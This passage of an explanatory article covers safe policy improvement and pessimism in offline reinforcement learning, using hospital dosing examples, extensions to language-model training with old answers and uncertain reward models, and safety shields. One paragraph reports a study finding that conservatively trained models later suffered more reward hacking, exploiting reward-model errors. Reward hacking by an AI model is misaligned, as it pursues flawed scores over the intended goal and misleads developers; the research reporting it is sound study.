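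The proof that the learner never falls below the existing policy assumes that the actor network can represent that policy. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the human data broke this assumption, because a person's next movement may depend on what they did earlier, while the network receives only the present state. Ordinary imitation also scored 0.0 on the object-moving records, which suggests that the difficulty lay in copying the demonstrators at all.

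The successes also depended on testing policies in the simulator, which Cheng and colleagues did to choose β separately for each set of records. A hospital could test policies this way only by using them to treat patients.

### Newer versions, including language models

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (*Deep SPI*, 2025) note that most guarantees against falling below the existing policy cover offline learning in problems small enough to list in a table. They extend the theory to neural networks trained while collecting new data, by keeping each update close to the current policy. On a 57-game Atari benchmark, their method matched or exceeded strong alternatives, including PPO.

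Language models face a version of the offline problem whenever training reuses answers that an older copy wrote, which developers often do because generating new ones is expensive. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by a constant δ below the group's average then acts as relative pessimism. The update for one answer becomes

(r − r̄ + δ) · ∇ log π = (r − r̄) · ∇ log π + δ · ∇ log π

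The baseline proof shows that the last term averages to zero if the current policy wrote the answers. If an older policy wrote them, the term pulls the current policy back towards the older one. Suppose a single parameter sets the odds of answer A against answer B, and the older policy gave A 80 percent of the time while the current one gives it 50 percent of the time. The average of ∇ log π over the old answers is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, which makes A more likely. Once the current policy also gives A 80 percent of the time, the average is zero. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise describes the term as imitation of an older version of the model.

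Cao and colleagues prove that, with a penalty for drift and a suitable δ, the trained policy can compete with any policy that the old answers cover well. Without the shift, their guarantee requires the answers to cover every policy the model might learn. The old answers cover the policy that wrote them, so the trained policy shouldn't perform much worse than that one once there are enough prompts. The guarantee is theoretical, and its measure of performance includes the drift penalty.

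Pessimism can also account for uncertainty in a reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) penalises a model more for departing from its reference policy on answers whose reward is uncertain. It shows that a model trained this way is less likely to underperform the reference policy than one trained without this adjustment. This is closer to relative pessimism than the method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), which samples several answers and picks the one with the highest conservative reward estimate. If one answer's estimated reward is 8 ± 4 and another's is 7 ± 1, it picks the second because its lower limit is 6 rather than 4. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a single adjusted reward from the whole range of rewards an answer might deserve, which developers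 can then use in ordinary training.

This kind of caution doesn't always produce a good answer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example where two answers both have a worst-case score of 0, so absolute pessimism can't identify the good one. If each answer is bad under some remaining reward function and good under another, relative pessimism would keep whichever answer the existing policy gives, with no evidence that it is right.

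Staying close to a reference policy can make later training riskier. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that models trained more conservatively on old data suffered more damage from reward hacking, meaning exploitation of errors in the reward model, when they later trained on fresh answers. Its explanation is that conservative training made the models' answers less varied and moved them into areas where the reward model had seen few examples. A developer who plans further training should check the later stages separately, even if the first stage had a guarantee.

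### Where data are thin, the old errors stay

A common offline method makes the fallback explicit by counting records. If an action has too few, the new policy must take it exactly as often as the existing policy does. The remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded action looks best. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the guarantee that such methods aim for:

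P(J(new) ≥ J(existing) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

The new policy may fall short by a small amount ζ, and by more than that with probability at most δ.

This protection can delay or prevent the correction of a mistake such as the wrong medicine dose. Suppose the existing policy recommends the wrong dose 99 percent of the time and the right one 1 percent of the time, and the method requires more than 7 records of an action before changing its probability. In 200 records, the right dose appears about twice, so the new policy must keep recommending it 1 percent of the time, even if it scored 10 out of 10 both times. The right dose would take about 800 records to appear 8 times on average. If the existing policy never recommends the right dose, collecting more of its records won't help the method learn to recommend it.

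The disadvantage of relative pessimism may be temporary if the existing policy keeps producing informative data. In the two-worlds example, the hospital could keep its policy for another year and see whether it earned 10 or 2. If it earned 2, the hospital would know it was in world 2 and could switch safely.

Collecting more data with the existing policy can't show which of two possible worlds is real if the policy performs the same in both. Suppose it always earns 5, while the alternative earns 20 in one world and 4 in the other. A rule that maximizes worst-case reward would keep the existing policy, and so would a rule that maximizes worst-case improvement over it. A small trial of the alternative would settle the question, losing 1 per use if the alternative turned out to be worse, but neither rule accounts for the value of that information.

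### When a fixed safety requirement should come first

If the existing treatment harms 5 percent of patients and the hospital's limit is 1 percent, a new rule that harms 4.9 percent can be an improvement and still be unacceptable. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual guarantee assumes the existing policy is safe and sets no lower limit on the new policy's actual safety. A fixed safety limit should therefore override the guarantee when nobody has established that the existing policy meets it. The limit should also take priority when a higher average reward could hide more frequent harm, as when a treatment helps most patients slightly more but injures a few more of them.

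Galesloot and colleagues add such a requirement with a shield, a filter that removes risky actions before learning begins. For each action, they calculate the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst case among the worlds that fit the data and the safest choices afterwards. The shield allows an action only if this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the largest acceptable risk.

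The shield corrects the existing policy too. If that policy takes three actions 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time and the first is too risky, the shield divides its 50 percent equally between the other two, which rise to 55 and 45 percent. The learner then tries to improve on this corrected policy and falls back on it where data are thin, so falling back no longer restores the dangerous action.

In tests on four simulated problems, with 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, the shield helped most when there were few records. In a maze based on Pacman, the average of the worst 1 percent of shielded results was better than the average of all unshielded results, whatever the number of records. With enough records, the shielded and unshielded versions usually performed about equally well.

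These tests didn't require a hard choice between safety and reward, because every unsafe state carried a negative reward. If the existing policy earned high rewards by taking risks, the shielded policy could earn less, because the safety requirement takes priority. The guarantee of improvement would then hold only against the corrected policy.

A shield needs someone to specify which states are unsafe, and a strict limit on risk requires a lot of data. Suppose an action could cause harm but never did in 100 records. Under the statistical bound that Galesloot and colleagues use, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error for each estimated probability, its risk could still be as high as 19.5 percent. The action would just pass a limit of 20 percent, but passing a limit of 1 percent would require about 38,000 harmless records.

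The limit also applies to each step separately, ignoring risks already taken. Two consecutive actions that each carry a 15 percent chance of immediate harm could both be allowed under a 20 percent limit, although together they carry a 28 percent chance of harm. A hospital that wants to limit the total risk to a patient would need a stricter limit at each step or a method that tracks accumulated risk.

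When no available action meets the limit, Galesloot and colleagues' program allows the action that comes closest and any others of nearly equal risk. This is a practical way to finish a simulation, but a hospital should probably send such a case to a doctor, because neither the program's choice nor the existing policy meets the limit.
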